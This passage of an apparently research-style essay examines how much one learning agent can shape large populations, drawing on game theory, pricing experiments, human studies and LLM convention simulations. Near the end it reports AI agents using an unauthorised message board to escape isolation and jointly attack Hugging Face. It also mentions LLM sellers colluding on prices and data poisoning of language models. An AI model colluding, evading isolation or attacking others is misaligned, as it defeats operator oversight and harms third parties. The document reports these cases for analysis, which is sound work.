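Blocs can arise from the way agents are trained. Souly and colleagues train shapers in groups. Each group plays against copies of the same co-players, and the next generation is based on the most successful groups. A change can therefore survive even if it helps only when every shaper in the group makes it. Sharing parameters does not by itself create a bloc. When copies of one agent learn by ordinary policy gradients, a method that reinforces actions according to their advantage, all the copies change together, but each copy's contribution to the change is calculated with the others' behaviour held fixed.

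Shapers can also move a large population by reciprocating. Suppose that in Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, *k* of the *n* agents are shapers, who each cooperate with a probability equal to the share of naive learners who cooperated in the previous round. A naive learner who cooperates loses one point but raises each shaper's probability of cooperating by 1/(*n* − *k*). Each cooperating shaper is worth two points to her, so she gains 2*k*/(*n* − *k*) points in return. She therefore comes out ahead by cooperating if more than a third of the agents are shapers, whatever the population size. With 100 agents, it takes at least 34 shapers to make all the naive learners drift towards full cooperation.

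Each of these shapers may still do better if she stops reciprocating. If 50 of 100 agents reciprocate and one of them switches to always defecting, the other 49 still make cooperation worthwhile for the naive learners, and the defector saves a point in every round in which she would have cooperated. A farmer in the cartel has the same temptation. Selection by group reduces it, because a defector's savings count only as part of her group's result.

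## Experiments with shaping agents as groups grow

Experiments on opponent shaping began with two agents, and many still use only two. Souly and colleagues extended them to groups of three, four and five. Tests with larger groups are scarce, so much of the evidence on group size comes from related work on repeated games, pricing software and human subjects.

### Three to five players

Souly and colleagues ran four games at each of the three group sizes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating co-player adds 2 points to a player's payoff. In the Tragedy of the Commons, a threshold game, everyone benefits if enough players pay. In Snowdrift, the players who shovel a road split a fixed cost, and one shoveller is enough to clear it for everybody. In Stag Hunt, each hunter pays 3 points, and a successful hunt gives every player 6 points times the share of players who hunted.

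Each episode had 100 choices, and each trial had 1,000 episodes. The naive learners were small neural networks with memory. Souly and colleagues used five random seeds to compare Shaper with LOLA and with groups of only naive learners.

With three players, a single Shaper exploited its co-players in every game. With four or five, its success varied, and it had particular trouble in Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, where cooperation is beneficial only if enough players cooperate. Shaper mostly achieved higher total welfare than LOLA. But as the groups grew, both methods lost their advantage over naive learning, and Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may not work well in the limit of many players.

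Other experiments used several shapers at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that welfare fell. In Snowdrift, extra shapers raised welfare by helping settle which naive learner did the shovelling. Extra shapers did not help in the other two games. Two shapers in a group of three learned to divide the roles, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but shapers in larger groups failed to coordinate.

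One third is also the share of reciprocating players above which naive learners gain by cooperating in this prisoner's dilemma. But that threshold can't be tested in groups this small, because one shaper makes up 33%, 25% or 20% of a group of three, four or five players, and two make up 67%, 50% or 40%.

### What changed besides the number of players

The range from three to five players is too narrow to show how quickly a shaper's influence declines. Between three players and five, influence would fall by 50% if it were proportional to 1/(*n* − 1) and by 29% if it were proportional to 1/√(*n* − 1). Five seeds are unlikely to distinguish the two rates, especially since total welfare measures influence only indirectly.

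The games also change in other ways as players join. In the Tragedy of the Commons, groups of four and five both need three cooperators. The following table shows the consequences if everyone cooperates half the time.

| Players | Cooperators needed | Chance of enough cooperators | Chance that a given player is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 38% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 38% |

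Souly and colleagues point out that agents searching at random succeed more often with five players than with four. The higher threshold could therefore explain a worse result with four players than with three.

The paper also gives conflicting rules for when the four-player Stag Hunt succeeds. The main text requires more than half of the players to hunt, but the formula in the appendix requires only half. Under the formula, two hunters out of four succeed, and each receives 3 points but loses 3 for hunting. Hunting then never benefits the hunter, whatever the others do. Under the rule in the text, a third hunter who makes the hunt succeed gains 1.5 points. We don't know which rule the experiment used, so we can't tell whether a shaper could have made hunting attractive to naive learners.

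In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's cooperation is worth as much to each co-player in a large group as in a small one, so its effect isn't diluted in the way the theorems about large populations assume. A lone shaper still becomes less effective as the group grows, because it has to spread its response over more learners. In groups of three or more, the learners no longer gain on net from cooperating when the shaper reciprocates in proportion to their cooperation.

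Shaper may also have been harder to train in larger groups. Its training favours the random parameter changes that score best, and with more co-players, scores probably vary more from trial to trial, which makes useful changes harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues list a single set of training settings for Shaper, so its weaker results in larger groups could reflect poorer training as well as weaker influence.

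### What a lone player can enforce

A theory of repeated games makes sharper predictions about control in groups. In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With such a strategy, one player can enforce a linear relation between her own payoff and the other player's, whatever the other player does. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended the idea to groups. Let *π* be the player's average payoff per round and *π′* the mean payoff of her co-players. By reacting only to the previous round, she can enforce

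*π′* = *sπ* + (1 − *s*)*l*,

where she chooses the slope *s* and the baseline *l* within certain limits. If *s* is 1, the strategy is fair, since her payoff equals the average of the others. If *s* is 0, she fixes the others' average at *l*. If *s* is between 0 and 1 and *l* is the payoff from mutual defection, she extorts. The others then gain on average only *s* times as much over mutual defection as she does, and 1/*s* is her extortion factor.

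The limits depend on the game. In a public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by a factor *r* before everyone receives an equal share. Hilbe and colleagues show that a lone player can fix the others' average only if

*n* ≤ 2*r*/(*r* − 1).

This control is possible with at most four players when contributions double, and at most six when they grow by half. In a group of 100, it requires a multiplier *r* of at most 1.02, so contributing hardly benefits the group. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, likewise found that a player can fix the others' total payoff only with few players or a small multiplier. When players discount the future, group size also affects how patient a player must be to exert control, according to *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with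 discounted payoffs* (2019).

Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to a public goods game with a contribution of 3 points and a multiplier of 2*n*/3. Under the condition, a lone player can fix the others' average payoff in a group of three, but not in a group of four or five. She must be able to offset whatever the others do to their own average, and her cooperation adds 2 points to it. With three players, her co-players can change it by only 1 point by both cooperating instead of both defecting. With four players, they can change it by 3 points, more than she can offset.

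Shaper's results also became mixed when the group grew from three to four members. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because Shaper had the most difficulty in other games.

The highest possible extortion factor for a lone player falls as well:

| Players | Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game with *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.67 |
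| 10 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 2.02 |

In the public goods game, a lone player can reach every value in this table by always defecting. The factor never falls below 2, but this is therefore not evidence that she keeps considerable power in groups of any size. She is free riding, and nothing she does gives the others a reason to contribute. If the other 99 players contribute one dollar each, for example, she receives 1.98 dollars and each of them has a net gain of 0.98 dollars.

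A lone player may have little influence on individual learners even with a less extreme extortion strategy. Her co-players' average payoff rises with hers, so as a group they do best by cooperating. Each naive learner, however, responds only to its own payoff, which cooperating can still lower. Fair strategies exist at every group size, but they determine only how the player's payoff compares with the average, not how high the average is.

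Players can regain control by forming an alliance. In a large public goods game where contributions are doubled (*r* = 2), an alliance can set the outsiders' average payoff if it includes about a third of the players, and it can extort them without limit if it includes half. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations with seven players, sufficiently large alliances earned the most when they were generous, because fair and extortionate allies hurt one another when they retaliated against outsiders. In the volunteer's dilemma, which resembles Snowdrift, an alliance can set outsiders' payoffs only if it includes all but one of the players.

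A shaper may succeed where no zero-determinant strategy can, because it only has to influence agents that learn in a particular way. Garcia Segura and colleagues found this with two language-model agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round. The shaper averaged 3.96 points and the naive learner 0.10. The researchers note that no extortionate zero-determinant strategy could earn that much.

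### Newer shaping experiments

The same shaper did well in several other two-player games. In matching pennies, where neither player has an advantage in equilibrium, it won 0.99 points a round. In a stag hunt, both players earned 3.96 points, compared with 1.30 when two naive learners played each other. The results held for opponents that initially chose one of the two actions about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the shaper's extra information alone can't explain its success. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which chose between two fixed actions. They showed that language models can shape each other in pairs, but not how this changes in a group.

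The largest group in these experiments had ten agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* simulates an economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. The experiments started with one company and one investor and added more of each. With Advantage Alignment, final total wealth stayed at about the same high level once there was more than one company and one investor. With ordinary learning methods that rewarded each agent for the group's total return, results got worse beyond two companies and two investors. Each comparison used ten seeds.

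But every agent in this experiment used Advantage Alignment, with all companies sharing one set of parameters and all investors sharing another. Sharing parameters stabilised Advantage Alignment but made the ordinary learners perform worse, so in the main comparison only the Advantage Alignment agents shared them. The experiment is good evidence that the method can train ten agents to cooperate, though some of this cooperation may come from the method's early bias towards cooperating. The experiment does not measure how much one shaper can influence nine naive learners, and no published experiment seems to have placed one shaper among tens of them.

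### Pricing algorithms as sellers join

In a 2020 study of algorithmic pricing, Calvano and colleagues let two sellers set prices with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run return of each action from experience. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to punish a rival's price cut and then return to the high price, so each seller's behaviour came to influence the other's.

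Such learning is slow, taking hundreds of thousands of periods in the earlier experiments, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). The paper explains that sellers can't learn to collude while their rivals are still trying prices at random, because those rivals don't punish price cuts. There is little evidence that firms often use Q-learning to set prices, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

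Language models can learn to collude much faster, but adding sellers slows them down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical language-model sellers took 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Groups of five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. Each average comes from only ten runs with one model.

Lee kept the number of sellers at four and varied the model. Markets of four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. All the models were cheap versions with little or no reasoning, and each market ran for 200 periods. The choice of model can therefore matter at least as much as adding one or two sellers.

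Lee also gives an example in which four sellers all charge the monopoly price of about 2.05. If one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08. The next table applies the same prices and demand formula to markets of other sizes.

| Sellers | Gain for the seller that cuts its price | Loss for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 72% |
| 4 | 70% | 61% |
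| 10 | 152% | 42% |
| 100 | 303% | 7% |

As more sellers join a market, each has a stronger incentive to cut its price, and each rival has less reason to react. But even with ten sellers, the loss to each rival is too large to ignore. Experiments with five or fewer sellers therefore provide little evidence about markets where one seller's effect on each rival is negligible.

In small markets, a few sellers can strongly affect the outcome without benefiting from it. In Lee's mixed markets, two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling. Gemini sellers tended to open at the highest price and raise market prices, but they earned less than Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which priced slightly below them. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a randomly pricing seller to a market of two language-model sellers. This reduced collusion more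 than a warning in the prompt or a penalty based on expected damages did. The added seller both enlarged the market and made it less predictable, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

### Human groups of up to nine

*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports the closest human counterpart to a controlled test of group size. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Games could end at any time and lasted a minute on average.

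In the basic version, everyone earned 14 points if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Between these cases, payoffs depended on the share of other players who cooperated. The four payoffs were the same for every group size, so in theory cooperation always required the same patience, and the participants' incentives were far above that level. When one player switched from defection to cooperation, the other player in a pair gained 8 points, but each co-player in a group of nine gained only 1. This experiment therefore includes the dilution that is missing from Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

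The average cooperation rate fell steadily from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. Full cooperation declined more abruptly, since pairs and groups of three often achieved it but larger groups rarely or never did. Cooperation improved with practice only in the small groups, rising between the first seven and last seven games by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. Suppose that each co-player is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until somebody defects. The chance that all co-players start by cooperating is then 1/2 in a pair and 1/256 in a group of nine. Participants also could not see who had defected, so they could only punish the whole group. The screen always showed the exact share of cooperators, so noise can't explain the decline.

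Cooperation sometimes rises as groups grow. Martínez-Martínez and Normann review a public goods experiment by Diederich and colleagues with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which larger groups contributed more. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) reports that, in games played only once, larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game but less in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can influence later behaviour in a one-shot game, so these differences must have another cause. A change in the cooperation rate therefore does not by itself measure how much influence each person has.

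### Designing a decisive test

A better experiment would place one shaper among naive learners with separate parameters, in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to at least 128. The experimenters would run each group again with the same random numbers but a naive learner in the shaper's place. They could repeat the series with a fixed share of shapers, say a tenth, to see whether influence depends on the number of shapers or on their share of the population.

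Experimenters should run two versions of the game, one in which an agent's effect on each co-player shrinks like 1/*n* and one in which it stays constant. As in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's design, the payoffs from full cooperation, full defection and unilateral deviation should otherwise stay the same as players join. Experimenters should also vary the amount of noise and whether agents see each individual's actions or only the total. If the game has a threshold, the required share of cooperators should stay as constant as whole numbers allow.

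The experiments should measure a shaper's influence on the learners separately from its gain from using that influence. To measure influence, the experimenters could force the shaper to change its behaviour by a fixed amount and record how each learner's policy changes. In the grain valley, each learner's response to one extra tonne should fall like 1/*n*, while the total response levels off. To measure the gain, they could let the shaper optimise freely and compare its return with the best possible return against learners that it could not influence. In the valley, this gain should fall roughly like 1/*n*².

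Measuring effects this small takes many runs. If the variation between runs stays the same, measuring an effect a tenth as large with the same relative precision takes a hundred times as many runs, for example 500 seeds instead of five. Using the same random numbers with and without the shaper would reduce this number, because much of the variation would cancel out.

Finally, the experimenters need to know whether a shaper that gains nothing lacks influence or is just poorly trained. They could include a game like the valley, where they can calculate the best plan exactly, and check at every group size whether training finds it.

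## Conditions under which one agent keeps its influence

The theorems about large populations rely on some or all of five assumptions: payoffs are bounded, nobody has much more weight than anybody else, outcomes respond smoothly to what people do, small effects have little time to grow, and people act independently. If one of these fails, a single agent may keep some influence however large the population is. (Precise monitoring can have the same result, because it lets others reward or punish one agent at a time.)

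### Stakes that grow with the population

Azevedo and Budish, Kalai, and Pai and colleagues all assume that payoffs lie within fixed limits. This assumption suits a bidder who cares only about her own bonds, but someone who cares about everyone an outcome affects has more at stake in a larger population.

In the bridge vote, a resident's chance of being pivotal was about 0.8/√*n*. Suppose she thinks the bridge would be worth *b* dollars to each of the *n* other residents, and values their gains as much as her own. The expected benefit of her vote is then 0.8/√*n* × *n* × *b*, or 0.8√*n* × *b*. With a million others, her chance of being pivotal is 0.0008, but the expected benefit is 800 times what the bridge is worth to one person.

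Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue on these grounds that rational altruists should vote. Brian (2008), in *Go Vote!*, agrees that voting is rational only for someone with some altruism, but he thinks their model makes "some fairly heroic assumptions".

The figure of 800 depends on the strong assumption that every other resident is exactly as likely to vote yes as no. The next table shows the expected benefit, in multiples of *b*, under three beliefs about the probability that each of the others votes yes.

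| Other voters | Exactly 50% | Anywhere from 45% to 55% | Exactly 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 10 | practically 0 |

In the middle column, she considers every probability from 45% to 55% equally likely. In a large electorate, the number of yes votes is then about equally likely to take any of *n*/10 values, so her chance of being pivotal is 10/*n*. The stakes grow in proportion to *n*, so her vote is worth ten times *b* at any size. If she knows that the others lean even slightly one way, the chance of a tie eventually falls much faster than the stakes rise.

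The same arithmetic applies to manipulation. Every anonymous voting rule is SP-L only as long as each voter's stakes stay bounded. Suppose that, under plurality rule, an altruist's favourite candidate is certain to finish third, and she thinks one of the two leaders would make everybody *b* dollars better off than the other. If she votes for that leader instead of her favourite, she can expect the gains in the table, which need not vanish as the electorate grows.

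Altruism also keeps the shaping term from vanishing as the number of farmers grows. When a thousand farmers in the valley each sold 6 tonnes and had a learning rate of 0.1, a selfish farmer's shaping term was 0.0006. Suppose that she instead maximises the total profit of all the farmers. If she sells one more tonne, the others together still sell about 0.1 tonnes less next season. Each tonne they give up lowers total profit by 6 dollars, whereas it raised her own profit by only 0.6 cents when she was selfish. Her shaping term is therefore about −0.6, a tenth the size of her own gradient, and it is almost as large with a million farmers. It makes her hold back a little so that the others expand faster.

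### Informational size

A trader who owns very little of a good can still move its price if her trades reveal what she knows. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* (McLean, Peck and Postlewaite, 2004) shows how much this influence depends on the number of informed traders.

In their example, the world is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2. In state 1, consumers value a type 1 widget at 25 dollars and a type 2 widget at nothing. In state 2, they value a type 2 widget at 10 dollars and a type 1 widget at nothing. Each producer privately receives a signal about the state that is correct with probability 80%, and then makes one widget of either type. Consumers don't know the state, but they can see how many widgets of each type are for sale. The price of each type is what they expect it to be worth.

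Suppose consumers expect producers to follow their signals. A lone producer who receives signal 2 can make a type 2 widget, which sells for 8 dollars because consumers think state 2 is 80% likely. If she makes a type 1 widget instead, consumers think state 1 is 80% likely and pay 20 dollars. She would therefore ignore her signal and make type 1, so following the signals cannot be an equilibrium. McLean and colleagues show that the same is true with two producers, but that following the signals is an equilibrium when there are enough producers.

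We can calculate how many are enough. If the others are honest, a producer with signal 2 earns 8 dollars on average by being honest too, however many others there are. The following table shows what she would earn on average by making a type 1 widget instead.

| Producers | Average price after a lie (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 12.94 |
| 5 | 9.46 |
| 7 | 7.58 |
| Very many | 5.00 |

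With seven producers, a producer no longer gains by lying. Adding consumers instead would not have reduced the incentive to lie, since consumers have no private information. In a market with two producers, each has as much influence when there are a million consumers as when there are ten.

A producer's evidence is as strong in a large market as in a small one. By making a type 1 widget instead of a type 2 widget, she always multiplies the odds that consumers assign to state 1 by 16. With two producers, this can raise the probability they assign to state 1 from 50% to 94%. With a hundred, the other widgets usually leave consumers so certain of the state that a factor of 16 makes no visible difference. McLean and colleagues describe such producers as informationally small but never informationally irrelevant.

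This requires the producers' signals to be independent given the state. If 99 of the hundred producers had read the same newspaper, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the remaining producer would have as much influence as if there were two producers in total. In the extreme case only one agent is informed, like Kalai's expert, whose choice mattered to everyone at any population size.

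### Neighbours and hubs

Many agents interact with only a few others, so their influence depends more on the number of neighbours than on the size of the population. If an agent's payoff depends on its own policy and the average policy of its *k* neighbours, the same calculation as for a whole population gives a shaping term of order 1/*k*, even if the population contains a million agents.

A well-connected agent, or hub, can have more influence. If a hub has a thousand neighbours who each have only four neighbours, it makes up a quarter of what each one responds to. The hub gains little when any one neighbour changes, but it can influence all thousand, so its shaping term is of order 1/4.

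Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured the power of hubs in a simulated naming game. Agents play in pairs, each choosing one of two words, and succeed if their words match. Each agent bases its choice on its five most recent interactions. To simulate up to 100,000 agents, the researchers used choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models, rather than querying the models live. Once a population had settled on one word, they replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other word. They then looked for the smallest share of committed agents that converted the rest at least half the time.

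This share depended heavily on where the committed agents were. The table below gives the median shares for the most uneven network, which had 10,000 agents. The last column is our estimate of the committed agents' share of all connections, based on the published distribution of connections.

| Position of committed agents | Share of agents needed | Share of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | about 18% |
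| Random | 16% | 16% |
| Least connected agents | 35% | about 17% |

The share of agents varies more than tenfold, while the share of connections hardly varies. The medians combine several models and word pairs, so we shouldn't read too much into the exact figures, but they suggest that a hub's power comes mostly from taking part in more conversations.

The best-connected agent in this network could have at most 100 connections, about 0.1% of the total. In the networks that Passaro and colleagues built, the maximum number of connections per agent grows like √*n*, so a single hub's share falls like 1/√*n*. An agent keeps a constant share only if its connections grow in proportion to the population, as they would for a coordinator who relays every message.

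*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) is more consistent with this than its title suggests. It finds that a network's connectivity explains almost none of the variation in where a population of language-model agents ends up. Passaro and colleagues found that the same word usually won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. The network mattered more for how many committed agents it took to overturn that word.

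### Thresholds

Kalai's theorem requires that small changes in the distribution of actions have small effects on payoffs, and the 1/*n* result for the shaping term requires that learners respond smoothly. If behaviour has a tipping point, one agent could in principle change everyone's behaviour, but only when the population is already one agent short of that point.

For language-model agents, tipping points in large populations seem to be fixed shares of the population. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a word can rise or fall with population size at first, but then settles at a constant value that depends on the model and on which word is established. In one case, 3% of the population could replace one word with another, which would be 30,000 agents in a population of a million, while the reverse change took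 more than 63%. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found a similar range, from 2% to 67%, and reported that below the threshold the population stays mixed and only the committed agents are sure to use the new word.

A single agent is more likely to keep its influence in a small population, where a few chance early agreements can decide which word wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that, for one pair of words, the stronger word won 63% of the time in the smallest populations shown, rising to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the populations grew. Above a certain size, early interactions no longer affected the result.

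Agents can more easily break or prevent a consensus than bring others to their own position. For some pairs of words, Flint and colleagues found that even the smallest committed minority broke the consensus, but that no group of any size could establish its own word. In the experiments in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, making 10% of the agents stubborn shifted the population's average position by at most 0.15, but reduced the rate of consensus from 91% to 17% for one model and from 100% to zero for another.

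All these results come from simulations of agents playing simple games. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that such simulations are still unreliable, because language models behave inconsistently and have their own biases.

Sometimes the threshold is an absolute number rather than a share of the total. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can corrupt language models of very different sizes, even though larger models learn from more data. The 1/*n* result depends on the learner averaging over all its data, so it does not apply where the learner can respond separately to rare inputs.

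When learners have different thresholds, one agent's effect depends on how many others follow. Suppose each agent who adopts a new behaviour leads an average of *r* others to adopt it in the next round. If *r* is less than 1, a single adopter leads to 1/(1 − *r*) adopters in total, including itself. That is two adopters if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9, whether the population is a thousand or a million. If *r* is greater than 1, the effect keeps growing.

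### Small pushes that grow

In a population of a million, one agent's push changes the average by about one millionth. If this difference grows by 10% with every update, it takes about 145 updates to become as large as the average itself. With a billion agents, it takes about 217. Making the population a thousand times as large therefore adds only about 72 updates, so over a long horizon one agent can still have a large influence even in a very large population.

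Whether a difference grows depends on how the agents learn. In a large valley where naive farmers have a learning rate of 0.1, the average crop moves a fifth of the way to equilibrium every season. If a farmer sells one tonne too many in one season, about a tenth of the disturbance is left after ten seasons. But with a learning rate of 1.05, farmers who have sold too much cut back so far that they then sell too little by an even larger amount. The error changes sign every season and grows by 10%.

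Opinions can behave in the same way. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) uses a formula by De Marzo, Castellano and García for a language-model agent that sees its peers' opinions. The agent adopts a given opinion with probability

½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where *m* is that opinion's lead over the alternative as a share of the population, and *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If all agents update at once, a small lead is on average *β* times as large after each update. A *β* of 1.1 therefore corresponds to growth of 10%. The paper notes that *β* can fall below 1 as a group grows, because the model becomes worse at perceiving which opinion is more common. Above that group size, small leads die out.

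The growth of an agent's push does not by itself let the agent choose the outcome, because the effects of chance grow too. If a million agents start evenly split and choose independently, chance typically gives one opinion a lead of about one thousandth after the first update, which is a thousand times the push from a single agent. By our calculation for a *β* of 1.1, one agent that holds the same opinion throughout raises that opinion's chance of winning from 50% to about 52% in a population of 10,000, and to 50.2% in a population of a million. Its influence falls as 1/√*n*, the same rate as a voter's chance of being pivotal.

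Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, studied how such growth affects mean-field games. They let all *N* agents play the strategy that is optimal in an infinite population and asked how much one agent could gain by deviating. If differences between population distributions cannot grow from one step to the next, this gain falls like 1/√*N* for a fixed horizon. If they can grow, the gain may stay large unless *N* is at least of order 2ᴴ, where *H* is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about a million agents for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

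The proof uses a game in which agents start out split at random between left and right, and any imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps until nearly everyone is on the same side. With a million agents, the initial random imbalance is about one thousandth, so it becomes large in about nine steps. A single agent's push of one millionth would take about 17 steps, and by then chance has already decided which side wins. The deviating agent gains because the crowd is no longer where the mean-field strategy assumes, not because the agent moved it. In the terms used for the gain from a lie, this is adaptation, not influence. The mean-field model can therefore be badly wrong about a large population even though no individual controls what happens.

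Yardim and colleagues show that the number of agents required can rise exponentially with the length of the game. This is consistent with Lacker's theorem, which applies to games of fixed length as the number of agents grows.

Learning may also never settle down. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied players who favour actions that would have paid well in the past. The payoffs were random numbers, drawn once for every combination of actions. Whether learning settles depends on the ratio between how fast players forget and how strongly they favour better actions. If different players' payoffs are unrelated, this ratio must exceed

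√(*e*(*p* − 1)),

where *p* is the number of players and *e* is about 2.718. The ratio required is 1.6 with two players and 16.4 with a hundred, so in a larger game players must forget faster or choose less sharply. In competitive games below the boundary, Sanders and colleagues mostly found chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they change the whole course of play.

These games differ from the large games in Kalai's theorem because a change in one player's action gives every other player a payoff unrelated to the previous one, so no player's influence shrinks as more players join. The result therefore does not show that chaos is common when payoffs depend on an average. Sanders and colleagues also simulated at most five players, and for larger numbers they relied on an approximate analysis of games with very many actions.

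In a chaotic population, almost any change in one agent's behaviour eventually changes the course of events, but steering events toward a particular result is harder. In earlier work on two players, *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer found chaos of such high dimension that the players' strategies were effectively random. If differences grow by 10% with each update, a shaper that wants a particular result 145 updates from now has to know the current average to within about one millionth, because any error in its knowledge grows as fast as the effect of its action.

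Acting repeatedly does not preserve one agent's influence if the population is noisy. Suppose that each season the weather changes each of a million farmers' crops independently by about a tonne. The average crop then varies by about a thousandth of a tonne every season. A farmer who usually grows 12 tonnes and can choose any amount from 0 to 24 can move the average by at most 12 millionths of a tonne in either direction, which is too little to offset even one season's weather.

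### Agents that act together

Azevedo and Budish assume that people's reports are independent draws, Kalai assumes that their types are independent, and Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that the noise in their outcomes is independent. Independence can fail because of a common cause, because agents communicate, or because one controller directs many of them. Of these, only communication and shared control necessarily give someone more influence.

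A common cause can even make an individual less influential. When the voter considered every probability from 45% to 55% equally likely, it was as if some news would sway all the others in the same direction, but she did not know which way or how far. The news had a large influence on the result, but with a million voters, this uncertainty reduced her chance of being pivotal from 0.0008 to 0.00001.

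A controller's influence depends on how many agents it directs. When outcomes depend smoothly on an average, a bloc moves the average in proportion to its share of the population, as the bloc of 100,000 farmers did in a valley of a million. In a close vote, a much smaller bloc can decide the result. If a million others vote at random, their yes and no votes typically differ by about a thousand. A controller with 1,000 votes then decides the result 68% of the time, and one with 2,000 votes, or 0.2% of the electorate, decides it 95% of the time.

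Agents who communicate can form such a bloc without a controller. Suppose 2,000 voters agree to hold a ballot among themselves and then all vote with its majority. If they are evenly divided, each member has a 1.8% chance of being pivotal inside the bloc, and the bloc decides the election 95% of the time. Each member's overall chance of being pivotal is therefore about 1.7%, more than twenty times what it would be if they voted separately. If the bloc instead follows one member's lead, as the computer buyers could follow the first purchase, that member has the influence of the whole bloc.

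AI agents may not act independently even when their operators intend them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Treating these agents as independent would have given each a weight of less than 0.1%, but those that joined the attack made up about 58% of the population.

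The number of agents that joined does not measure any single agent's influence, because the agents were working on the same kind of task and some might have behaved alike without communicating. To measure one agent's influence, an experimenter would have to remove its messages, run the population again, and count how many of the others still joined.
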